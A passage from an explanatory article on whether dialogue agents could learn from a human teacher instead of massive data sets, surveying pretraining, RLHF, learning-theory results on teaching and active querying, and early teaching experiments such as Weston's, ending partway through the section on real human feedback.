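# Interactive learning from a human teacher as an alternative to training dialogue agents on massive data sets

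## Two ways to build a dialogue agent: large data sets and a human teacher

A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that converses with people in ordinary language to answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks. The companies behind these systems train them first on trillions of words of text, then on large sets of human judgements about which answers are good. Interactive learning from a human teacher is an older idea. A person talks to the system, answers its questions and corrects its mistakes, and the system improves from those exchanges, roughly as a child or an apprentice would. The British mathematician Alan Turing sketched this idea in 1950, and researchers have returned to it ever since. It is still disputed how much of the data such teaching could replace, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of data.

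### How companies build a dialogue agent today

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Engineers split a huge body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

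Some developers publish how much text they train their models on. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) reports a lower total, about 12.5 trillion, but token counts depend on how the text is split into tokens. Some of Motif 3's tokens span several words, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared.

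A language model that has only been pretrained contains a lot of knowledge but is hard to talk to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained version named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules, and the rights of plant breeders.

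Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then moves it towards answers that people like, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. In the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution.

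Most of the human judgements enter at preference tuning, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow requests. They show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. With these choices they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally the first model answers many more requests, and an algorithm shifts its weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that

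P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. People judge a limited number of pairs and the reward model scores everything after that, so any bias in the original choices carries over into the later scores.

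The choices carry little information. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models in 2022, they discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference and treated all the remaining preferences as equally strong. They had first trained the reward models on votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies shape the values of their models, reports both details.

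DeepSeek has since dropped this kind of reward model. Its engineers write that RLHF traditionally needs "extensive human annotation". For V4, they had the model itself judge answers against written criteria and trained it to judge better. They report better performance from a minimal set of human annotations. They also trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then used those models as teachers for a single model, which learned to match their outputs on text it had produced itself.

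### Learning from a teacher

Interactive teaching runs in a cycle. The learner, which is the model being trained, answers a question or tries a task. The teacher responds with an answer, a correction or a rating. The learner updates before its next attempt, so a good teacher responds to its current mistakes. In RLHF, people also react to a model's attempts, but they do it in bulk, their reactions reach the model through a statistical summary, and they never find out whether the model learned from their feedback.

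*Teaching Machines to Converse*, Jiwei Li's 2020 Stanford dissertation, describes a practical gap that interactive learning should close. Developers train a bot on a fixed data set and release it, and then people phrase things in ways the data did not contain. Li wanted a bot that kept learning from the people it talked to. In many experiments, though, the teacher is simulated by a program or another model. A simulated teacher is cheap and can run indefinitely, but it may be nothing like a human being.

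The teaching signal is what the learner gets from one exchange, and it comes in five main kinds. In an example from *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016), Mary goes to the hallway and then to the kitchen, and the learner, asked where she is, answers "bedroom". A demonstration would let the learner watch an expert student answer the question correctly. The teacher could instead supply the answer, "kitchen", or give a rating, which here is "no". In a comparison, the teacher ranks two attempts without necessarily approving of either. A correction in words can contain a hint (she is downstairs) or a reason.

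Some of these give the learner much more information than others. Suppose the house has six rooms, three of them downstairs, and the learner has no idea which one Mary is in. The answer removes all of its uncertainty, about 2.6 bits. The hint gives one bit. The "no" rules out one room of six, which gives about a quarter of a bit, and a comparison between the bedroom and the bathroom gives no information about Mary. Weston noticed that a beginner that learns only from praise rarely has anything to learn from, because it is nearly always wrong.

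One remedy is active learning, in which the learner chooses its questions to learn as much as possible from each answer. For example, a learner trying to identify a room from yes-or-no answers may need five questions if it guesses room by room, but at most three if it asks about the floor first. Li distinguished three situations in which a bot should ask: when it doesn't understand the wording, when it fails to connect the facts it has, and when it lacks the fact it needs.

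The lesson also has to be kept somewhere, and the easiest place is the conversation itself. A large model can use what someone told it a few minutes ago without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning, but the lesson is lost when the conversation ends. Models can now take in much longer conversations than before, and DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at once. The lesson can also be kept as a stored memory, a note that software saves outside the model and inserts into later conversations. It remains available after the conversation ends, but the software has to find the right note at the right time. Only the weights hold a lesson permanently, and changing them takes further training, which affects everyone who uses that copy of the model.

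Where an agent stores what it learns matters most when the teacher is wrong. Teacher error is any signal that misleads the agent, whether through mistake, ignorance, politeness, bias or malice. If the error stays in the conversation, the damage ends when the conversation does. An error in a stored memory affects one user until someone deletes it, while an error in the weights of a shared model also affects users who never met the teacher.

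### A strong claim, a weak claim and some arithmetic

People who propose teaching as an alternative to large data sets can mean two different things. The strong claim is that teaching can replace pretraining, so a learner could start with little or no language and learn it from a teacher. The weak claim is that teaching can replace only the large sets of human judgements used after pretraining.

A first way to assess the strong claim is to calculate how long one teacher would need to speak as many words as a large data set contains. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off, produces about 26 million words a year. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens correspond to about 25 trillion words, which would take the teacher some 940,000 years. The conversion is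 loose because much of the data is not English prose. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per hundred tokens, which works out to between 750,000 and a million years. Motif 3's smaller total would still take more than 400,000 years. At the largest batch size in DeepSeek's training run, a single adjustment of V4-Pro's weights used 94.4 million tokens, equivalent to nearly three years of the teacher's talk.

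One person therefore could not speak the training data aloud. The strong claim instead depends on a learner with much higher sample efficiency, meaning that it improves far more from each example. To finish in ten years with one teacher, it would have to learn as much from each word as pretraining does from about 94,000. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the data DeepSeek used, but experiments are needed to find out whether a machine can do the same. A million teachers could produce the same number of words as the training data in about a year, but that would be much like collecting a massive data set.

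The weak claim is more practical. If a teacher needs one minute to compare two answers (an assumption, and an optimistic one for long answers), a working day yields 480 comparisons and a year about 175,000. The teacher also starts with a pretrained model, which can use a correction such as "that was too formal" the first time it receives one. Under the strong claim, the learner starts without language, so it cannot use corrections in words, the richest signal, at the stage when it has learned least.

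A fall in the number of human ratings is not evidence that teaching works, because DeepSeek has already cut its use of human judgements by using a model as the judge. A test of the weak claim has to show that exchanges with a teacher replaced the ratings.

### The case for teaching

Turing's argument for teaching a machine began with the labour of programming one. He estimated that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation might need a program of about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and he assumed as a first approximation that educating the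 machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

Turing did not think that rewards and punishments would be enough. He reasoned that if the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem that way would be punished many times before learning it. Turing therefore thought the machine would also need a language in which to take instructions. The same limit explains why a bare "no" conveys only a quarter of a bit, and it applies to the ratings and comparisons used in RLHF. Turing had tried teaching a machine himself but did not consider the experiment a real success.

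Two of Turing's remarks bear on teacher error. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the pupil. In his sketch of how a machine might come to obey instructions, one of the machine's established propositions is that everything the teacher says is true. This proposition leads the machine to do its homework when told to, but it would also lead the machine to accept a false lesson.

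Pretraining has made the labour argument obsolete, because a model now gets most of the adult program from existing text instead of having it written by hand. Weston, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, gave a different reason for teaching. He wrote in 2016 that most language research trained systems on fixed sets of labelled examples, whereas people learn language by using it to communicate. Almost any reply from a partner, he argued, contains something to learn from, whether or not the partner means to teach. He wanted an agent that learned while it conversed, and he tested small ones with simulated teachers. He conceded that researchers dispute how much feedback helps children learn grammar, and that the evidence that it helps is stronger for second languages and for students.

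The fact that people learn through conversation proves that such learning is possible, but not that a neural network can do it, or that conversation would be the most efficient way to teach one when so much text is already available.

### The case against, and a third view

The best-known argument against relying on human knowledge is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based it on seventy years of AI research. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make it sensible to build in what people know, but computing power keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods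 had already beaten systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Each time, human knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off and general methods of search and learning did better.

Sutton's argument applies less clearly to a human teacher, because his target was knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand. A correction in conversation is something the system can learn from, and learning is one of the two methods he recommended. His argument about cost does apply. Computing gets cheaper and an hour of a person's attention does not, so a method that needs more teaching for every improvement will fall behind one that needs more computation. This objection would not apply to a method that uses a few lessons to direct a great deal of computation.

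Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think that human data of every sort is nearing its limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. They also object to training agents on expert ratings, because an expert rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, and the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. On this view, a person who has eaten a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a better signal than an expert who has only read the recipe.

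Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working against a program that checks proofs. That thousand-to-one ratio is impressive, but mathematics suits their argument unusually well because a program can reliably check every proof. Nothing comparable exists for tactful advice or a clear explanation. Later practice partly supports them. Lambert's account shows that learning from checkable results is now a regular stage of post-training, but DeepSeek still pretrained on 33 trillion tokens first, so learning from experience has so far supplemented human data.

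Silver and Sutton still give the human teacher a role. If a user asked for help with fitness, for example, the system might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust it using the user's reports of satisfaction. A small amount of human data could thus guide much more learning without human supervision. They also see a safety benefit, because people could correct a badly chosen goal along the way, though they add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Because this design needs few lessons from the teacher, each one has a large effect. A user who claimed to be satisfied out of politeness would change the goal for all the rest of the system's learning.

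## What theory says about how many lessons a learner needs

Suppose a booking agent has to learn the highest price a user will pay for a hotel room, a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000. The user accepts every price up to her limit, say 637 euros, and refuses every price above it. Assume for now that all her answers are correct. The number of lessons the agent needs depends mainly on who picks the prices.

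### One price, learned three ways

If nobody picks the examples, the agent sees random prices with the user's answers, as in a log of old bookings. A cautious agent uses the highest accepted price as its estimate. This estimate is within 10 euros once the agent has seen one of the ten highest acceptable prices, 628 to 637. A random price has a 1 per cent chance of being one of these, so the chance that n prices all miss is 0.99^n. This first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the agent needs about 300 examples for 95 per cent confidence. A bolder agent, which guesses halfway between the highest accepted price and the lowest refused one, needs about 150. Either agent needs ten times as many examples to make its estimate ten times as precise.

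An agent that asks its own questions does much better. It first asks whether the person would pay 501 euros. Whether the answer is yes or no, 500 possible limits remain. Further halving leaves 250, 125, 63, 32, 16 and then 8. After seven questions, every remaining price is therefore within 10 euros of the true limit, with certainty rather than 95 per cent probability. Three more questions identify the exact limit, for a total of ten. Nine would be too few, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations and there are 1,000 possible limits.

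A teacher who knows the limit needs only two examples, one showing that the user accepts 637 and one showing that the user refuses 638. (If the limit were 1,000, one example would be enough.) Getting both examples by random sampling would take about 1,500 draws on average. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses this kind of problem to argue that teaching needs its own theory. With n examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly like 1/n if the examples are random and like 1/2^n if the learner chooses them, whereas two examples from a teacher are enough to eliminate it.

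### When choosing the questions helps

Let e be the share of future cases that the learner may get wrong, which is 1 per cent in the price example. A rule with a higher error rate passes q random tests with probability at most (1 − e)^q. With N candidate rules, (ln N + ln(1/d))/e random examples are enough to rule out every such rule, except with probability d. In the price example this is about 990, more than the 300 above, because the formula doesn't use the order of the prices. Either way, the number of random examples grows like 1/e, whereas halving needs only about log(1/e) answers. At an error of one in ten thousand, 1/e is 10,000 and halving takes 14 questions.

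That advantage can disappear. Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that it depends on the rule being learned, even within one simple family of rules. A user might distrust cheap rooms, be unable to afford expensive ones, and accept only a band of ten consecutive prices that could lie anywhere. Almost every question gets a no, and a no rules out very little. The agent can do little better than try 10, 20, 30 and so on until it hits the band, which takes about 50 questions on average and 99 at worst. Random prices would take about 100 on average, so choosing the questions saves only half of them. But if the band covers a quarter of the range, about four random questions find it, and halving then locates both edges.

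The user can also save the learner about fifty questions by volunteering one price she would accept. Only ten positions for the band then remain, and the learner can identify the right one with four questions.

Dasgupta's general measure is the fraction ρ of pairs of rival rules that a good question breaks up whatever the answer. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ answers. For a price limit, ρ is one half, but for the narrow band it is about e, so the learner needs at least about 1/e answers, as it does with random examples.

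Hanneke (2012) later softened this in *Activized Learning*, proving that if the answers contain no errors, any method that learns from random examples can be converted into one that asks questions and, in all but trivial cases, eventually needs fewer answers. The saving may appear only at high precision, once the agent has found the band. An agent can also be right long before it can know that it is. If the user refuses every price, the agent can guess this correctly from the start, but it needs a hundred refusals to rule out a ten-euro band.

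A learner that chooses its questions badly can waste most of the teacher's time. In RLHF, where the teacher compares answers, Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some existing methods can keep asking for uninformative comparisons for an exponentially long time.

### Which questions a teacher can answer

So far the agent has asked about one price at a time. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares six kinds of question, two of which matter most here. In a membership query, the agent asks about a single case, such as whether the user would pay 501. In an equivalence query, the agent proposes a whole rule ("you'll pay anything up to 500"), and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong. Angluin called a teacher who can answer both kinds "minimally adequate".

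A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to it and whether a proposed description of it is correct. If the description is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

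Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner must ask. For example, a user might book a hotel if it has any one of several combinations of features, such as a pool and a gym, or a sea view and breakfast. The agent begins with a rule that accepts nothing, and the user responds with a hotel she would book. The agent removes that hotel's features one at a time, asking each time whether she would still book it, and restores a feature if she says no. It adds the remaining combination to its rule, proposes the new rule and repeats the process with her next counterexample. With 40 features and 21 combinations, Angluin's bounds give at most 22 proposals and 840 questions about single hotels. If the user rejects wrong proposals without giving counterexamples, the agent must ask more than a million questions to learn some rules of this size.

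Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly. Few people could examine a list of 21 combinations and find the flaw. She proposed testing the rule on random cases instead. By the same arithmetic as in the first example, a rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests. Membership queries can also be impractical. A program learning to recognise tumours would have to ask about X-rays, and it may not be able to generate a realistic one with only the features it wants to ask about.

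### How few examples the best teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report they published in a journal in 1995, turned the question round and counted the examples that an ideal teacher would need. For each rule in a set C, find the shortest list of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the longest of these lists:

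TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest list that only c fits).

Teaching the price limit takes two examples. These examples have to work for every learner that never contradicts an example. Without this condition, teacher and learner could agree that showing the price 637, whatever the answer, means the limit is 637, and every lesson would take one example.

Very simple rules can still be hard to teach. Suppose there are 1,000 hotels, and the user either would stay in any of them or refuses exactly one. If she refuses one, the teacher only has to show that refusal. If she would stay in any of them, the teacher has to go through all 1,000, since any hotel left out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns proved that, in a set of rules as hard to teach as this, removing a single rule reduces the teaching dimension to one. The number of examples a learner needs therefore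 depends heavily on which other rules it considers possible.

A learner needs fewer examples when the user insists on a few features and doesn't care about the rest. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* quotes Goldman and Kearns's formula for this case: with r relevant features out of n, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. For 3 relevant features out of 50, that makes five examples. The teacher first shows two acceptable hotels that share the three features and differ in all the others, which proves that the others don't matter. The teacher then shows three unacceptable hotels, each wrong on just one of the three features, a different one each time. For random examples, the general formula gives about 5,800 in the same case, at 1 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence.

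A perfect teacher needs five lessons, but ordinary people teach much less efficiently. In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) had 60 crowdworkers teach a chatbot to sort news articles into four categories by telling it which words mattered, with 20 articles to work through. The chatbot started with a score of about 20 per cent. Some of the most successful teachers raised it to about 70 per cent, while the least successful lowered it to 10, and the number of words taught did not account for the difference. Chhibber and Law note that people seldom find the best sequence of examples unaided because they teach as they would teach another person.

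### Learning a language from examples alone

All these learners receive refusals as well as acceptances. A model in pretraining mostly receives sentences that people chose to write, with nothing to mark which sentences would be wrong. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language this way. In his setup, a language is a set of strings, and the learner starts with a collection of possible languages. It receives the strings of one of them in any order and guesses the language after each string. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold compared this with learning from an informant, who also tells the learner which strings do not belong to the language.

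The price example shows why that makes a difference. Without the ceiling of 1,000 euros, the user may have any limit or none. If the agent hears only the prices she accepts, it must eventually settle on the highest price so far to be right about every possible limit. But a user without a limit can then keep making it wrong. She accepts prices up to 100 until the agent settles on 100, then prices up to 200 until it settles on 200, and so on. An agent that at some point concludes that there is no limit will be wrong about a user whose limit is the highest price it has heard. Refusals solve the problem, because the agent can assume that there is no limit until it hears one, after which only finitely many limits remain.

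Gold proved the equivalent for languages. If a learner sees only examples of sentences in the language, it cannot identify every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and even one infinite one. The regular languages are such a collection, and human grammars are more complex than those. With an informant, who tells the learner whether a given sentence is in the language, a learner can identify the regular languages and much richer classes.

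Angluin later found exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from examples alone, if one ignores limits on computation. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) restate her condition in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*: every language must have a finite "tell-tale" set of its own strings, such that no smaller language in the collection contains them all. "No limit" has no tell-tale, since any finite list of accepted prices also fits some finite limit.

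Gold's theorem supports the conclusion that either a child considers only a restricted collection of languages, or what the child hears carries more information than a bare list of strings in arbitrary order. Some cognitive scientists go further than the theorem warrants and take it as support for the view that children are born with knowledge of grammar, since adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong.

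A dialogue agent also has an easier job than Gold's learner, because it only has to produce acceptable sentences, which it can do without identifying the whole language. Someone who knows that a seller accepted 40 euros can safely offer 41 without learning the seller's minimum. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only examples can eventually produce nothing but valid new strings. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning to talk from text alone.

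However, the learner may never know that its output has become correct. Gold's *Language identification in the limit* describes a stricter standard, under which the learner must announce when it is right. Mansouri and colleagues apply the same idea to producing sentences. They show that a learner that can ask whether particular strings belong to the language can always settle on one fixed set of outputs, but can't always be certain that the set is correct. Similarly, one well-chosen example from a teacher is enough for a learner to eventually produce correct output for any countable collection of languages, but for some collections the learner needs far more examples before it can be sure. These theorems address what is possible eventually and give no figure for how many words a learner of English would need.

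### What wrong answers cost

A single wrong answer can make halving fail. If the user whose limit is 637 euros mistakenly refuses 501, the agent discards every price above 500. She truthfully accepts every later price, so the agent climbs to 500 and stops there, 137 euros too low. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, she will answer all ten questions correctly only about 35 per cent of the time.

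Information theory gives the price of such slips. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1, H(p) is 0.47, so each answer carries 0.53 bits. The agent needs about 10 bits to single out one price among 1,000, so it needs about 10 / 0.53, or 19, answers.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Questions for the exact limit |
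|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 340 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These figures are roughly the minimum for a reliable result. Good strategies come close to them by keeping a probability for each price and never ruling any out completely. A cruder method is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. At a 10 per cent error rate, asking each of the ten questions seven times finds the exact limit about 97 per cent of the time, but that takes 70 questions, which few users would be willing to answer.

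Repeating a question helps only if the user's slips are independent. If she wrongly believes her employer caps hotel rooms at 500 euros, she will refuse 501 however often the agent asks. Her answers are all consistent with a limit of 500, so after ten questions the agent arrives at the wrong price with no sign of an error. It needs a source without the same mistake, such as a colleague or the employer's written policy. Asking why she stops at 500 might also reveal the false belief.

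People answer least consistently near their limit, which is where halving concentrates the agent's questions. This does more harm than errors at a fixed rate, which multiply the number of questions but still let halving work. If a user accepts a certain price 55 per cent of the time, the agent must ask about that price about 270 times before the majority answer is right with 95 per cent confidence. If the user accepts it 51 per cent of the time, the agent must ask nearly 6,800 times.

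If errors in the answers may fall anywhere, even the best rule will disagree with some of them. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that the number of answers needed to come within e of that rule's error rate then grows like 1/e², even in active learning, where the learner chooses its questions. Halving e therefore quadruples the number of answers needed, whereas without noise it would add only one.

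In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke proved in 2025 that choosing questions always helps under such noise, which had been unclear for almost twenty years. The main term in the number of answers needed is always smaller than for random examples, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time, good questions cut the main term to roughly a tenth, up to a constant factor. This saving is much smaller than the drop from 300 examples to seven.

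### Feedback in words

A teacher in conversation can say much more than yes or no. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, built a theory of learning from comments. The agent tries something and receives a comment, but never sees the score for its attempt. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each describing in words what the user wants, and drops those that the comments contradict.

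The main example is a solution of L steps with S options at each step. Finding the user's price limit fits this example if the agent has to state the limit as three digits, with 000 standing for 1,000, so that L is 3 and S is 10. If the user says only "right" or "wrong", the difficulty is of the order of S^L, here 1,000. This is far worse than the ten questions of the halving method, because a guess at the exact limit is nearly always wrong and each "wrong" rules out only one price. If she says which digit is the first wrong one, the difficulty falls to S × L, or 30. If she also corrects that digit, it falls to L, or 3, and if she gives the whole price, it falls to a constant. For ten steps with ten options each, the four difficulties would be ten billion, 100, 10 and a constant.

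Xu and colleagues call their measure of difficulty the transfer eluder dimension. It is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit the comments so far but differ on how good that attempt will be. They proved that, by this measure, learning from comments is never harder than learning from scores alone, provided the agent can tell good attempts from bad using the comments.

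They also designed a method called HELiX. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest achievable score. Over T attempts, its total shortfall from the best possible score is guaranteed to grow no faster than about T^(3/4), multiplied by the square root of the difficulty and a term for the size of the hypothesis set. The bound on the average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many attempts. Under stronger assumptions about how the agent checks hypotheses, halving it takes four times as many.

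The guarantee holds under three conditions. First, the true hypothesis must be in the set, and the agent must know which actions would be good if a given hypothesis were true. Second, the agent must be able to check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. Third, the comments must be unbiased, which means that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. Comments with careless slips can still meet this last condition, but those from the user with the false belief about her employer do not, nor do those from a user who praises everything out of politeness.

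In practice, Xu and colleagues had a language model propose the hypotheses and score the actions. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more reward with HELiX than when it reasoned to a single action each time. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two games and one older model, and the games always give accurate feedback. The researchers left open whether language models can propose hypotheses that are varied enough and faithful to what has happened.

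*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a later, more cautious method, TRACE, which tests each requirement it extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, one version of TRACE succeeded 73 per cent of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42 per cent for the prompting methods tested. When the experimenters corrupted the extracted requirements, TRACE held up better than a method that accumulated them without testing, provided that it could still detect false ones. To detect a human teacher's false belief, it would need evidence that did not come from the teacher.

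### What a real dialogue lacks

Most of these theorems assume a fixed target, but the most a user would pay can change while the agent is asking about it. Someone who has just heard "would you pay 900?" may find 650 more reasonable than she did a minute earlier. The theorems also count every question equally, while people tire and give up. And the learner understands the questions and answers from the start, so finding a price in ten questions is not evidence for the strong claim that teaching could replace pretraining.

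The hardest assumption to drop is that the learner starts with a known set of candidate hypotheses. The agent that needed ten questions knew that the answer was a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and that the user accepted everything below it. Even theories designed for language models assume something similar. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) assumes that a known formula, with the right parameter values, gives the true probability of every human preference.

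Doubling the number of possible rules adds only one question, so in principle 1,000 yes-or-no answers could single out one rule among 2^1000. The harder parts are keeping track of which rules are left and finding suitable questions. Angluin noted that an explicit list of the rules is infeasible in most domains. The agent would also need questions that split the remaining rules evenly and that a person could answer, but with this many rules, a question that splits them evenly might be a page long and incomprehensible.

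Pretraining helps because it gives a model a sense of which hypotheses are plausible. If experience of similar travellers makes the booking agent 90 per cent sure that the limit is one of twenty usual figures, it can ask about those first and needs about six questions on average instead of ten. The weak claim, that teaching could replace only the later human judgements, starts from a model with this advantage. The same expectations slow the agent down when a user's limit is not among the twenty figures, because it then needs about eleven questions.

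The right rule may also be missing from the set. Suppose the user pays up to 637 euros when breakfast is included and up to 590 when it isn't. The ten questions will still produce a number. If she accepts 600 on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, an agent that allows for slips will treat one of the answers as a mistake. A person would probably tell it, "It depends on breakfast." To use that remark, the agent has to add a kind of rule it hadn't considered, but the theorems apply only once the rules have been listed.

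## Experiments that taught small agents through dialogue

Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups tried to teach small programs through conversation. Most of the programs started with little or no knowledge of language, so these experiments come closer than most to testing the strong claim that a teacher could replace pretraining. They also test the theorems' assumption that the learner can understand a teacher's reply. Large pretrained models have since surpassed all of these systems.

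### Learning from what the teacher says next

Weston used two sets of questions. One, bAbI, has 1,000 training questions about short stories in which people move between rooms, such as Mary going to the kitchen. The other has about 96,000 training questions about films, and the learner could look things up among about 85,000 facts. The teacher was a script with six ways of saying "right" and six of saying "wrong". The learner was a memory network, a small neural network that finds the stored sentences most relevant to a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer.

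Weston compared ten kinds of supervision. In the simplest, the learner imitated an expert student. In four others it got a rating, either alone or with the correct answer, a hint or a relevant fact. Correct answers usually also earned a reward, a signal outside the text, like a nod. One version withheld the reward half the time and another always withheld it. Two more made the learner ask for help first, and the last mixed imitation with ratings. Weston generated all the dialogues in advance, using answers from a program that was right 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time, so the learner did not train on its own answers.

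A learner can imitate the rewarded answers in such transcripts and ignore the rest, but if only 1 per cent of the answers are right, it learns nothing from the other 99 per cent. Weston's alternative, forward prediction, uses all the answers by training the learner to predict what the teacher will say next.

Suppose Mary is in the kitchen, the recorded answer is "bedroom", and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen." The network reads the story and the question, but not the reply, and gives each room a probability. It then blends the rooms in proportion to their probabilities and adds a marker for the recorded answer:

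o = Σ pᵢyᵢ + p_a β

Here yᵢ is the list of numbers that represents room i in the network, pᵢ is that room's probability, p_a is the probability of the recorded answer, and β is the marker, another list of numbers. The network uses o to predict which of many possible replies the teacher will give.

If the network gives the kitchen 90 per cent and the bedroom 2 per cent, the marker has a strength of only 0.02, which leads the network to predict a "no". Most of the rest of o represents the kitchen, which helps the network predict the correction. If it instead gives the bedroom 90 per cent, it wrongly predicts a "yes". Training raises the probability that the network gives to the teacher's actual reply, and the network can predict such replies reliably only if it identifies Mary's location. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict replies and took the most probable room as the network's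 answer.

The table shows the percentage of film questions that each method answered correctly when only 1 per cent of the recorded answers were right. A network that imitated an expert student scored 80 per cent.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Imitating rewarded answers | Forward prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 26 | 24 | 34 |
| "No" and a hint | 28 | 42 | 32 |
| "No" and a relevant fact | 26 | 33 | 40 |
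| "No" and the right answer | 27 | 58 | 62 |
| The same, with no rewards at all | 21 | 58 | 50 |

Better replies from the teacher did not help the learner that only imitated, because it did not use them. Without any rewards, forward prediction more than doubled its score when the teacher supplied the right answer, and it scored at least 98 per cent on the story questions when given corrections.

Forward prediction did much worse when the teacher said only "yes" or "no". On the stories it scored 93 per cent when half the recorded answers were right, but 30 per cent when 1 per cent were right, probably because a learner can then always predict "no" and be right 99 per cent of the time without learning where anyone is. The wrong answers also had to be varied. When Weston replaced about half of them with "bathroom" in a version where half the recorded answers were right, accuracy fell from 93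 to 68 per cent.

### Comments from real people

In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, from the same Facebook laboratory, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had the learner give its own answers, starting from random guesses. On the story questions, a learner that imitated its own rewarded answers improved from 74 per cent accuracy after the first round of training to 98 per cent after the sixth. A learner trained by forward prediction reached 99 per cent in the first round, but fell to 30 in the fourth, recovered to 100 and then fell to 29.

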